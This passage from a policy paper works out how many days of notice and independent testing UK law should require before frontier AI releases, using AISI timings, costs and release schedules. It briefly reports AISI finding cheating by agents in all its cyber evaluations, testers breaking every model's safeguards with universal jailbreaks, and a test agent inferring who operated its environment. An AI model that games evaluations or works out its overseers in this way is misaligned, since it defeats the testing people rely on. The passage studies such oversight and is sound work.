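Developers will also worry about leaks, because a launch date is commercially sensitive. According to Fladgate, Elon Musk has proposed that competing laboratories test one another's models before release, but this would reveal the date to the rivals best placed to exploit it. A public authority bound by confidentiality is a safer recipient. The Australian committee recommended a related protection for incident reports, under which regulators could not penalise companies on the basis of information they were required to disclose. A UK law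 could protect honest forecasts in the same way, so that a developer whose launch slips by three weeks would not be penalised for its first estimate.

### Whether release should wait

If Parliament required only notice, developers would file a page or two and keep their launch dates. Ministers would avoid a dispute with Washington and could keep the system they have defended. In February 2026 Baroness Chakrabarti of the Joint Committee on Human Rights observed that the UK has no prior approval regime for AI like the one it has for medicines. Narayan replied that AI was "much more similar to, say, the internet", according to the oral evidence for *Human Rights and the regulation of artificial intelligence* (2026). At the Labour Party conference that autumn he said that he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill", as Breese (2026) reported in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier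 AI safety*. A notice duty would give MPs a dated record to use when questioning him. Safety groups want much more, but Parliament could pass a bare notice duty quickly and strengthen it later. Until then, a developer could announce a model and still refuse to let anyone test it.

A guaranteed testing window would remove that possibility. The developer would have to give AISI working access for a set number of days before release, but AISI could not block the release, whatever it found. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, point out that AISI depends on the goodwill of the companies and that its access has been under threat. A legal window would address that weakness. Ministers could also keep AISI as a technical body, which the Tony Blair Institute's paper described as essential to AISI's good relations with developers. Evaluators would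 get the "meaningful access" that MPs on the business committee asked for.

Careful developers also have a reason to support a window, because rivals could no longer gain a week by cutting their tests. In November, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, included testing, auditing and independent evaluators among his principles for AI legislation, according to IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'*.

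Safety groups can cite *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024), which surveyed 76 experts in fields including AI safety, critical infrastructure and weapons about 27 ways of reducing risk. The three that stood out were outside audits before deployment, risk assessments before deployment, and the sharing of incident reports and security information. The survey recorded opinions, so it doesn't settle how long an audit needs or whether an audit works without a power to stop the release.

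A fine may not be enough to guarantee the testing period, since a developer in a close race might pay it and launch early. Parliament could instead make release unlawful until the period ends. This standstill would be mild, because it would end on a known date whatever the tests found.

Under a full standstill, release would wait for clearance. Liam Byrne, who chairs the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, argued for strong control in the committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026): "we cannot allow AI companies freedom to unleash dangers they cannot control". Some campaigners want to act much earlier than release. ControlAI's draft would make it a crime to develop superintelligence, which it defines roughly as AI able to overpower or circumvent the armed forces, government and police. Stan (2026) reported in *70 UK lawmakers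 want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* that more than 70 MPs and peers asked Burnham to support a ban proposed by the Labour MP Alex Sobel, and that the government said it was not the right approach. For ministers, the best argument for a standstill is that they would not have to improvise an emergency order the night before a dangerous launch.

Developers' best argument for a mandatory wait is that it would apply to all of them equally. The heads of four leading laboratories endorsed a slowdown in September, although Mark Zuckerberg of Meta argued that companies already had strong incentives to move at a safe pace. Endorsing a slowdown is easier than accepting a regulator's veto. In early December it was still unclear how much oversight the companies would accept, according to Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026).

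The American AI Security Act falls between a testing window and a veto. The NSA would have 30 days to evaluate a model, with one possible 30-day extension. Release would generally depend on the developer carrying out the NSA's recommendations, but the developer could go ahead if the government missed its deadline. Gottheimer argues that outside testers lack the capacity and security clearances to replace a government review. Under his bill, the burden of understaffing would fall on the public, who would get an unreviewed model, whereas the burden of the EPA's backlog falls on companies.

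The other bill, which Anthropic said reflected its own proposals, would leave the decision to a judge. Mehr News Agency's *تلاش آنتروپیک برای دخالت در قانونگذاری هوش مصنوعی*, a Persian summary of reports by Reuters and Politico, says the government could halt a model only over a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in harm, or of more than 50 people being killed or injured. Independent evaluators who found an immediate danger would have to tell the Commerce Department within 72 hours of finishing their work, and the department could then go to court. If they finished two days before a launch, they could lawfully report a day after it. A court procedure of this kind therefore needs a standstill, or a testing window that closes well before release.

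For models that stay on the developer's servers, the strongest option is a guaranteed testing window with a bar on release that ends automatically. The authority should be able to extend it once, in writing and for a reason that a court could review. The developer can still withdraw such a model if later tests go badly, which limits the harm from a missed deadline. A veto would add some protection, but it would also create a queue, and a company could respond by launching in Britain last. Parliament would still need a power to restrict a service after launch. A US House bill of July 2026 would let the government shut down or restrict risky models (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*).

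### Models whose weights the developer will publish

A power to shut down a model has no effect on copies people have already downloaded. *Beyond the binary*, from the European think tank Centre for Future Generations, argues that people can alter open models to bypass their safeguards. It proposes tiers of openness, with developers opening a model only when credible evidence shows they can control its risks.

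In a 2024 paper, the Tony Blair Institute judged that open release had so far benefited research and innovation, and that restricting it would require a high standard of evidence. It also expected that open release might become a problem as models grew more capable. That is a reason to collect the evidence through notice and testing before deciding on restrictions.

The GMO rules offer a way to reconcile these positions. Most open models would need no permission. A developer would need written clearance to release one that passed a set level of ability in cyber attack or biology, and could not treat a lack of reply as approval. The authority would have to decide by a deadline, and the developer could appeal if the authority missed it. Otherwise an understaffed office could block open publication by never replying.

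A developer could shorten the wait by first offering the model through its own servers, so that testers and ordinary users could find problems while the developer could still fix them. Publishing the weights would then be a separate release with its own notice. Giving the weights to even one partner should count as a release too, because that partner's copy could leak.

The rule would do little about many of the open models that worry MPs. Chinese developers publish a growing share of these models, and the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee acknowledged that most leading developers, in both China and the US, are outside the UK's jurisdiction. A Chinese company with no British business could release its model without waiting, and AISI would have to test it after publication.

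### When the model changes after notice

The business committee proposes reassessing a system after a material change, but legislators would have to define "material". ControlAI's draft has a usable definition, though written for a different purpose. An improvement counts if someone with relevant expertise, given the evidence reasonably available, would consider it a meaningful increase in ability. Ministers could specify tests and thresholds that would indicate such an increase without being conclusive.

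The developer should report every planned change to the version it will release, and the effect on the clock should depend on which tests would have to be repeated. A new checkpoint can alter any ability, so testers would need to rerun the decisive tests. If the developer adds tools, such as a web browser or a program that runs code, testers would need to repeat the tests in which the model acts as an agent. Weakening the safeguards would require less work if testers have already examined the model without safeguards, because they know what it can do and need only find out who could now make it do so. The clock should restart only if the change puts the model in a different category, for example if the developer decides to publish the weights.

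Suppose a developer faces a 30-day standstill, the length in the American bill. It gives notice on day 0 and plans to launch on day 30. On day 20, it replaces the checkpoint with one that has had more training, connects the model to a web browser and relaxes a cyber filter for some customers. Testers receive the new version on day 21 and spend two days running the same short set of tests on both versions.

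If the results are close and the browser makes no difference, the launch stays on day 30. Testers use the remaining days to check the relaxed filter.

Suppose instead that the new version completes a simulated network attack that the old one could not. Testers need ten days to repeat the decisive tests, from day 23 to day 32, and three more to report. The developer can launch on day 36, six days late. A rule that restarted the whole period would delay the launch to day 50, while a rule that ignored changes would allow the stronger model's release on day 30 with only a week of further testing. The developer could also launch the old version on day 30, with the original filter and without the browser, and notify the new one as an update.

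Testers can't base the comparison on a single score, because luck could explain it, as it could have with AISI's two rounds on Mythos Preview. They would need to run more attempts or look for the same improvement across several tests, which is easier if they have prepared the comparison in advance.

A developer might abuse the rule by submitting a weak version and replacing it late, but it would gain nothing, because the extension restores the testers' lost time. The authority might abuse it by treating trivial changes as reasons for delay, so a second extension should require the developer's consent. If the developer makes another material change and refuses more time, it should have to launch the version that testers have examined and notify the authority of the newer one separately.

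## How many days: a worked timetable for UK releases

After a developer gives notice, four things have to happen before release. AISI needs working access to the model, it has to run its tests, it has to make sense of the results, and the developer needs time to act on them. The notice period is the sum of these steps:

N = S + T + A + R

S is the time for setting up access, T for testing, A for analysis and R for the developer's response. All four are in calendar days because automated tests continue at weekends.

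AISI can run different tests side by side, so T only has to cover the slowest test and any repeat on the final version. If it has too few staff or machines to do this, it has to run the tests one after another. T then becomes the total time for all of them, and the notice period has to be longer.

### Setting up access

Access can be quick when the developer and tester already know each other. METR saw GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's visible reasoning a day after OpenAI handed over the first checkpoint. A new arrangement takes longer, because they must first agree on confidentiality, security and what data the developer may keep. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), OpenAI gave outside assessors early checkpoints and final launch candidates of GPT-5 under non-disclosure agreements. It offered not to retain the testers' data, though before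 deployment it did so only where technically feasible.

Security may take the longest. Louise Marie Hurel of RUSI, a defence think tank, warned that the security risks of giving outsiders access remain "poorly mapped and inadequately standardised", according to Compare the Cloud's *RUSI report finds AI safety evaluations riddled with security gaps*. AISI reported on 1 October 2026 that it had made its own test environment more secure but that work remained.

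Most of this can be done before any notice arrives. If AISI and each large developer keep a standing agreement and a tested connection, S falls to a day or two. Embedding evaluators in the companies, as an Australian parliamentary committee wants, would reduce it further.

### Tests that take hours and tests that take months

The quickest tests are automated question sets, in which software puts hundreds of questions to a model and scores the answers. Once the questions exist, a run should take hours, or a day or two with repeats, though writing a good set takes much longer. More computing power does not always improve the results. On a set of health questions, every model that AISI tested reached its best score within the usual amount.

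Simulated cyber attacks are different, as AISI found when it varied how much computing, measured in tokens, its agents could use. *More compute, more capability*, which MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026) dates to 3 July, reports the results. With 2.5 million tokens per task, AISI estimated that the best models could complete cyber tasks that take a person roughly 2 hours 80% of the time. With 50 million, they could complete 14-hour tasks at the same rate. About 8% of AISI's narrow cyber tasks were solved only with 10 million tokens or more. No model completed "The Last Ones", the 32-step attack on a company network, with fewer than 30 million.

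A tester who stops at 2.5 million tokens could therefore report that a model is much less dangerous than it is. Larger budgets take more time as well as more money. AISI can run ten attempts at once on ten machines, but the steps within each attempt have to run in order. If we assume an agent uses 1 to 5 million tokens an hour, an attempt with 2.5 million tokens takes at most two and a half hours, one with 50 million takes 10 to 50 hours, and one with 100 million takes up to about four days. In a test by Epoch AI that AISI cites, a model used up to a billion tokens to rebuild existing software. At the same speeds, a billion-token attempt would take about 8 to 42 days.

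This part of the sum will probably grow. AISI found that the number of tokens an agent needs for a task rises almost in proportion to the time a skilled person would take to do it. It had earlier estimated that the length of the cyber tasks that models can complete doubles every 4.7 months. If both trends continue, the number of tokens needed to test a model at its limit will grow by a factor of 3.5 to 6 in a year. Faster computers will offset some of that, but a number of days fixed in an Act could be too low within two years, so ministers should be able to change it by regulations.

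Experts also now take longer to defeat safeguards. AISI's testers once needed minutes to find a "universal jailbreak", a method that gets round a model's safety rules on many kinds of request. By December 2025 they needed several hours, a roughly 40-fold increase, according to UKTN's *AI safeguards improving but still vulnerable report finds* (2025). They still broke every system they tested. Assuming "several" means five hours, another 40-fold increase would mean 200 hours of work for one expert, or five working weeks. Five experts might finish in one week if the work divides neatly. Testing safeguards also has no natural end, because a failed attack shows only that these testers did not succeed in the time they had.

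Human trials take the longest. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI models help beginners with the laboratory skills needed to make a virus. The researchers recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience and randomly assigned them to use either the internet alone or the internet plus leading models without safety classifiers. The participants worked in a real laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions between 26 June and 22 August 2025.

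Four of the 77 people with AI models completed the central sequence of three tasks, compared with five of the 76 without, which was not a significant difference. The group with AI did somewhat better at growing cells (69% succeeded, against 55%) and tended to get further through each procedure. When the researchers pooled all the tasks after the trial, they estimated that AI multiplied the success rate on a typical task by about 1.4, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62.

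Eight weeks and 153 people were therefore not enough to distinguish a modest benefit from none. The trial would have needed roughly 300 people in each group, four times as many as it had, to have a good chance of detecting a doubling of the internet group's 6.6% success rate. The paper appeared on 18 February 2026, 180 days after the last session, and developers had released newer models by then.

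A trial like this takes longer than any practical notice period. An authority could instead run trials continuously on models already in use and compare the results with those models' scores on question sets. It could then use a new model's scores to judge it within days. Hong and colleagues' results suggest caution about relying on scores alone, since the models in their trial did well on biology benchmarks but helped beginners only a little.

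### Reading the results and acting on them

Large sets of agent tests produce a lot of text. For *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts*, AISI staff analysed 6,390 records of what agents did during tests, many of them dozens of pages long. If each took ten minutes to read, one person would need 1,065 hours, or about 27 working weeks. Testers therefore have to use software to pick out the records worth reading. AISI has since released a tool for this, and another that ends a test once further attempts would add little. Testers still have to read the selected records, because AISI found cheating in all its cyber evaluations, and scores can be too high or too low.

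The developer's response depends on what the testers find. METR sent OpenAI its draft on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max five days before release, which was enough time to correct facts but probably too little to change the model. Adjusting a filter might take days, and retraining might take weeks. Restricting who gets the model is quicker than either. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1* (2026), the two are the same model with different safeguards. Anthropic released Fable to everyone and Mythos only to approved organisations. A developer that can already run two versions could respond to a bad finding by releasing the less guarded one only to vetted customers.

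### The sum for three kinds of release

The table adds up the time for the four steps for a minor update, a major new model on the developer's own servers, and a model whose weights the developer will publish. Nobody has published a breakdown of this kind, so every number in the first four rows is an assumption informed by the evidence above.

| Step (calendar days) | Minor update | Major new model | Open-weight release |
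|---|---|---|---|
| Set-up | 1–2 (assumed) | 2–5 (assumed) | 3–7 (assumed) |
| Testing | 2–5 (assumed) | 10–21 (assumed) | 21–42 (assumed) |
| Analysis | 1–3 (assumed) | 3–7 (assumed) | 5–10 (assumed) |
| Developer's response | 1–4 (assumed) | 3–7 (assumed) | 7–14 (assumed) |
| Total | 5–14 | 18–40 | 36–73 |

For a minor update, testers only need to compare the new version with one they already know. They can rerun the question sets and a few decisive cyber tests, which takes two to five days.

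For a major model, the 10 to 21 days of testing consist of 7 to 14 days for the slowest test and 3 to 7 days to repeat the decisive tests on the final checkpoint. This assumes that AISI tests cyber abilities, biology and safeguards at the same time. If one small team had to work through the tests in turn, with 2 days on question sets, 14 on cyber attacks and 14 on safeguards, testing would take 37 days including a 7-day repeat, and the high-end total would rise from 40 days to 56.

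Open-weight models need longer testing because anyone who downloads one can train it further. In October 2026 AISI reported that one possible safeguard for open biology models, removing dangerous material from the training data, worked but may not hold up if someone fine-tunes the model afterwards. Testers would have to do that fine-tuning themselves and then repeat the other tests. The timetable also gives the developer longer to respond, because it can't fix the released model afterwards.

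A recent Chinese release shows that some testing can be done quickly. Moonshot AI opened its Kimi K3 model to users on its own servers on 16 July 2026 and published the weights eleven days later, according to *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026), a paper on the timing of open releases. AISI and CAISI listed a preliminary assessment of the model's cyber abilities among posts dated 23 July, four days before the weights came out, and found the model weaker than the leading American closed models. This first look at one risk therefore took at most a week, but it was only preliminary, and the model turned out not to be at the frontier.

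Open models lag behind the frontier, which also helps AISI prepare. In July, AISI estimated that recent open models matched the cyber ability of closed ones released 4 to 7 months earlier. The gap was 6 to 10 months for most of 2025. While a gap remains, AISI will usually have tested a similar closed model before an open one arrives.

### Four Anthropic releases in 66 days

Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 on 24 July 2026, Fable 5.1 on 1 September, Opus 5.5 on 22 September and Sonnet 5.5 on 28 September. The gaps between them were 39, 21 and 6 days. The table shows when Anthropic would have had to give notice of each release under three possible notice periods.

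| Model | Release | 14 days' notice | 30 days' notice | 60 days' notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 | 24 July | 10 July | 24 June | 25 May |
| Fable 5.1 | 1 September | 18 August | 2 August | 3 July |
| Opus 5.5 | 22 September | 8 September | 23 August | 24 July |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 28 September | 14 September | 29 August | 30 July |
| Most periods running at once | | Two, 14–22 September | Three, 29 August–1 September | Three, 30 July–1 September |

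With 14 days' notice, the periods would barely overlap, but that is less than the 18-day minimum for a major model. With 30 days, three would overlap only from 29 August to 1 September, and AISI would have been finishing its work on Fable 5.1 when the notice for Sonnet 5.5 arrived. With 60 days, three would overlap for more than a month. Anthropic would also have had to give notice of Opus 5.5 on the day it launched Opus 5, and of Sonnet 5.5 six days later. It may not have had a version of either worth testing.

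The average number of notice periods running at once equals the length of the notice period divided by the average gap between releases. The average gap here is 22 days, so 14 days' notice gives an average of 0.6 periods at once, 30 days gives 1.4 and 60 days gives 2.7.

A lighter tier would reduce the overlap. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Sonnet 5* (2026) reported that the June model came close to the larger Opus 4.8 in overall performance but was much less able than Anthropic's Opus models at cyber tasks. If Sonnet 5.5 was also much less able at cyber tasks and AISI's first tests confirmed this, a 14-day period would have been enough, and no more than two periods would have run at once.

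Version numbers are a poor guide to the right tier. Anthropic released Fable 5.2 on 9 November, ten weeks after Fable 5.1. Goel reported in *Anthropic launches Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 with faster AI capabilities* that the company said its cyber and biology safeguards were as robust as before and blocked fewer harmless requests. But Anthropic presented Mythos 5.2, the same model with fewer safeguards, as its most capable for cyber security engineering, and said the model found more software vulnerabilities than earlier ones. A developer could call such a release a minor update even though testers would have good reason to treat it as a major one.

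### What this demands of AISI

Several developers often release models at once. Between 9 and 18 November 2026, the three largest American laboratories released six new models, counting Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 as one, according to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026). Alibaba released a seventh, Qwen4-Max. With 30 days' notice, the six American notice periods would all have overlapped from 19 October to 9 November. With 14 days' notice, they would have overlapped from 4 to 9 November.

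A longer notice period would have made this cluster easier to handle, because AISI could have spread out the work. This example assumes that each of the six models occupies one testing team for ten days and that the other steps take the shortest times in the table. With 18 days' notice, AISI would have no slack, so all six tests would overlap and it would need six teams. With 20 days, it would need four. With 30 days, it would need only two: one could test Fable 5.2, Gemini 4 Hydrogen and GPT-6.2 Astra in turn, while the other tested Gemini 4 Carbon, GPT-6.2 Sol and Gemini 4 Neon. The last tests would end on 12 November, leaving six days for analysis and the developer's response before Neon's release.

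That schedule has no slack for a late checkpoint or a sick colleague, so AISI would want at least three teams. AISI would also have to test more models than it is used to. It tested a little over 30 in its first two years, and Anthropic alone would release about 17 a year if it kept up its pace from July to September.

The government promised AISI an additional £120 million on 24 October, days before the Budget, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. 10 Downing Street later put the Budget's total for testing frontier AI, AI-powered cyber defences and the protection of public services at £500 million. Assuming 12 people per team and £150,000 a year per person with overheads, six teams would cost £10.8 million a year, or £43 million over four years, a little over a third of the extra money.

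Computing looks affordable too. AISI's July analysis used 78 narrow cyber tasks. Ten attempts at each, with 50 million tokens per attempt, would use 39 billion tokens. Anthropic charges $8 per million input tokens for Fable 5.2, according to CNA's *Anthropic unveils new Fable, Mythos models as competition heats up*. At that price, the tests would cost about $312,000, or $15,600 with 2.5 million tokens per attempt. The actual cost would depend on how much text the model writes, which costs five times as much, and how much it rereads, which costs far less. Developers may also give AISI free use.

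A shortage of skilled staff is therefore more likely than a shortage of money to limit testing. Few people can break safeguards or read an agent's records for signs of cheating, and AI companies want to hire them too. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee named access to talent and voluntary cooperation as the two things that had made AISI's work possible. A law that starts with 30-day periods before AISI has three full teams would risk a backlog like the EPA's.

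### Would developers skip the UK?

Ministers worry that developers will respond to new duties by launching elsewhere first. The main evidence on such delays is *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, the study by the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) that Smith cited. It covers 375 language model releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. It compares each EU and UK release with the US one and uses public sources to judge the most likely reason for any difference. Figueiredo (2026) reported the results on 29 June in *GDPR — not AI Act — delayed release of frontier AI in Europe*.

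Developers delayed or withheld 11% of releases in the EU and 7% in the UK. Meta did so most often, for about 26% of its releases in the EU and 15% in the UK. The UK never had to wait for the model that ranked highest at the time on Epoch AI's index of capabilities. The EU waited 71 days for the web version of Claude 3 Opus while the model ranked highest, although software developers there could use the model from the start. Delays became rarer over time, and GovAI found none for publicly released models in the first five months of 2026.

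GovAI counted 68 delays or non-releases and tentatively attributed 56 of them to regulation. The count probably includes a model twice if its developer held it back from both markets, since 11% and 7% of 375 add up to about 68. In nine cases the main cause was something else, such as a shortage of computing power or missing language support. The main regulatory cause was data protection law, especially its rules on training models with personal data. GovAI found no strong evidence that the EU's AI Act had caused delays, but the Act's duties on these models had applied for only ten months of the period and the Commission couldn't yet enforce them.

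These findings support Smith's claim that regulatory friction has delayed British access to models, but they are limited evidence about the effects of a duty to notify. Data protection law can make a product unlawful until the company changes how it trains or runs the model. A notification duty requires only a date, a form and access for testers, and the delay it causes has an upper limit. The study also has not been formally peer reviewed and relies on outsiders' judgements of companies' motives. Because it measures delay relative to the US, it would miss a developer that postponed its launch everywhere to meet one country's requirements.

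GovAI suggested that American national security measures might now be the greater barrier to European access. Export controls cut British users off from Anthropic's Fable 5 for up to 18 days in June 2026. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), a paper on export controls and national AI capability, uses the UK as its example of a dependent state. Britain's main public AI supercomputer, Isambard-AI, draws about 5 megawatts, while a single frontier training cluster draws 25 to 35 times as much. Britain can pay for AI services, expertise and its own testing, but it can't guarantee continued access to American models. A notice rule that made developers launch in Britain last would add to the access problem.

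### What a day's delay costs and what testing may save

A 30-day notice period delays a launch by less than 30 days. A developer that sets its launch date six weeks ahead and finishes the model on time loses no time. One that wants to launch eight days after choosing the final checkpoint, as OpenAI did with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, would lose up to 22 days, or less if testers accept an early checkpoint and repeat only the decisive tests on the final one. During the delay, customers keep the previous model and miss only the improvement.

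Testing is worth the delay if

p × s × H > D × v

Here p is the chance that the tests reveal a serious danger, H is the harm that would follow, and s is the share of that harm the developer can prevent by acting before release instead of afterwards. D is the number of days lost, and v is the value to the UK of each day with the new model instead of the old one.

This example assumes that D is 10 days, v is $2 million a day, s is one half and H is $1 billion, the level of damage at which Anthropic's draft American bill would let the government go to court. The delay then costs $20 million, and testing pays for itself if the chance of finding such a danger is above 4%. If a day's access is worth only $200,000, the threshold falls to 0.4%.

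No one knows these numbers well enough to calculate a notice period, but the right period still depends on them. For a model on the developer's servers, s is modest because the developer can still withdraw it. For open weights, s is close to one, which justifies a much longer wait for the same chance of danger, p. A minor update has a low p and justifies only a few days.

Notice also gives defenders time to fix weaknesses, even if the release goes ahead. In October, Narayan said that a central monitoring service had helped cut the time government bodies take to fix known weaknesses from 50 days to eight, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*. If AISI learned on day 10 of a 30-day period that a new model could exploit a common flaw, defenders would have 20 days to fix it before attackers had the model.

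### Leaks, urgent fixes and early clearance

The longer an authority knows a release date, the more people can leak it. The date can also move share prices. Anthropic's *Announcements* lists the release of Fable 5.2 on 9 November and the start of its roadshow for selling shares to the public on 10 November. Once an AI company's shares are traded, its next launch date may count as inside information, and officials who know it should not deal in the shares. The authority could limit the risk by keeping a list of everyone who knows the date and by accepting a range of dates, rather than an exact date, until 14 days before launch.

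The test environment can leak as well. In April, AISI described an experiment in which an AI agent inside a closed test system identified AISI by name, inferred who was operating it and reconstructed a timeline of some of AISI's research. An authority that tests several companies' models would have to keep them on separate systems.

Urgent fixes need a narrow exception, because waiting would prolong the danger. A developer that discovers people are getting round a safeguard should be able to tighten it at once, as long as it tells AISI within 24 hours, the same limit that the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill sets for reporting serious cyber attacks.

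Deciding what to do is harder when defenders want a new model quickly. On 22 October governments and companies around the world shut down websites after AI models found critical flaws in PHP, a widely used programming language, according to The Straits Times. To get a stronger model to security teams immediately in such a week, the law could allow developers to release it to named defenders on the day of notice, for no more than 14 days and without publishing the weights, while testing continues. The PHP case suggests that such a release will seldom be necessary, since models already in use found the flaws.

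Early clearance would benefit far more releases. AISI could use the first few days to compare a new version with its predecessor on a short set of decisive tests, and clear the model on day 5 if it found no meaningful increase in ability. American merger authorities suspended early clearance when they were busy, so a UK law should require AISI to say by a fixed day whether it is continuing the tests. If AISI misses that deadline, the developer should be free to release a minor update that runs on its own servers, but should still need AISI's clearance to release the weights of a model with dangerous abilities.

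### Proposals that name a number of days

Most published proposals that specify a number of days are American. President Trump's June order allows up to 30 days, and the American AI Security Act would give the NSA 30 days and one 30-day extension.

Anthropic's draft bill sets only a 72-hour deadline for reporting an imminent risk from a biological weapon, a cyber attack or a model escaping its developer's control. Under the framework behind the draft, the rules would apply only to makers of very large models with yearly AI revenue above $500 million or a yearly AI research budget above $1 billion, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). A start-up below both thresholds would therefore not have to give notice, however capable its model.

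The EU code's minimum of 20 business days, or four weeks, is longer than the 10 to 21 days of testing assumed for a major model. Using the EU minimum instead would bring the total for all four steps to between 36 and 47 days. Code signatories can run much of this evaluation themselves before any authority knows about the model, so the UK testing period can be shorter if AISI checks the developer's work instead of repeating all of it.

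British proposals are vaguer. Ludlam and colleagues' account of the human rights committee's proposals gives no number of days, and neither does Mondaq's *Digital Explainer* on the Lords amendments about AISI or the summary of the business committee's report. Piper Alderman's account of the Australian committee's report includes a call for clear deadlines for reporting incidents, but gives none for notice before release.

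The 30 days in one of the two American texts came from bargaining, and no explanation was published for the 30 days in the other, a bill. The figure is near the middle of the 18 to 40 days calculated above, which is encouraging but not independent proof, because that calculation also rests on assumptions.

### Candidate periods

The periods below run from the day AISI has working access to the model, so that neither a late handover nor an American review uses up the time.

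| Release | Candidate period | Evidence | How firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor update, safeguards no weaker | 14 days; cleared on day 5 unless AISI continues testing | Sum of 5–14 days; METR drafted a report in 10 days; AISI and CAISI assessed Kimi K3 within a week | Fairly firm, if testers know the previous version |
| Major new model on the developer's servers | 30 days, with one extension of up to 14 | Sum of 18–40 days; the EU code's four weeks of evaluation; two teams could have handled November's six American releases | Moderate; depends on AISI's staff |
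| Open weights, dangerous abilities possible | 60 days and written clearance, with one extension of up to 14; time on the developer's servers counts | Sum of 36–73 days; further training can undo safeguards | Weak; no published test of this length |
| Open weights, no such abilities | 30 days; cleared early if first tests confirm it | Kimi K3 assessment; open models trail closed ones by 4–7 months | Moderate, while the gap lasts |
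| Tighter safeguard or security fix | No wait; tell AISI within 24 hours | The reporting limit in the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill | Firm |
| Emergency release to named defenders | Notice the same day; limit of 14 days | PHP flaws, October 2026 | Weak; seldom needed |
| Human trials | Outside the notice period | 8 weeks in the laboratory, then 180 days to publication | Firm |

The 60-day period for open weights has the least support, but an error there would be the hardest to correct. Parliament could reduce the burden on developers by counting the time a model has already been available on their own servers. If this rule had applied to Kimi K3 and AISI's tests had pointed to dangerous abilities, Moonshot's eleven days of hosted access would have counted, and it would have had to wait another 49 days to release the weights. AISI's first assessment found no such abilities relative to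 the frontier, so the 30-day period would probably have applied, and testers could have cleared the weights even earlier.

The 30-day period should come into force only when AISI has the teams to use it. Parliament could start with 14 days for every release in the first year, so that AISI sees each model and learns how long its tests take. Parliament could then let ministers raise the period by regulations once AISI has published those times.
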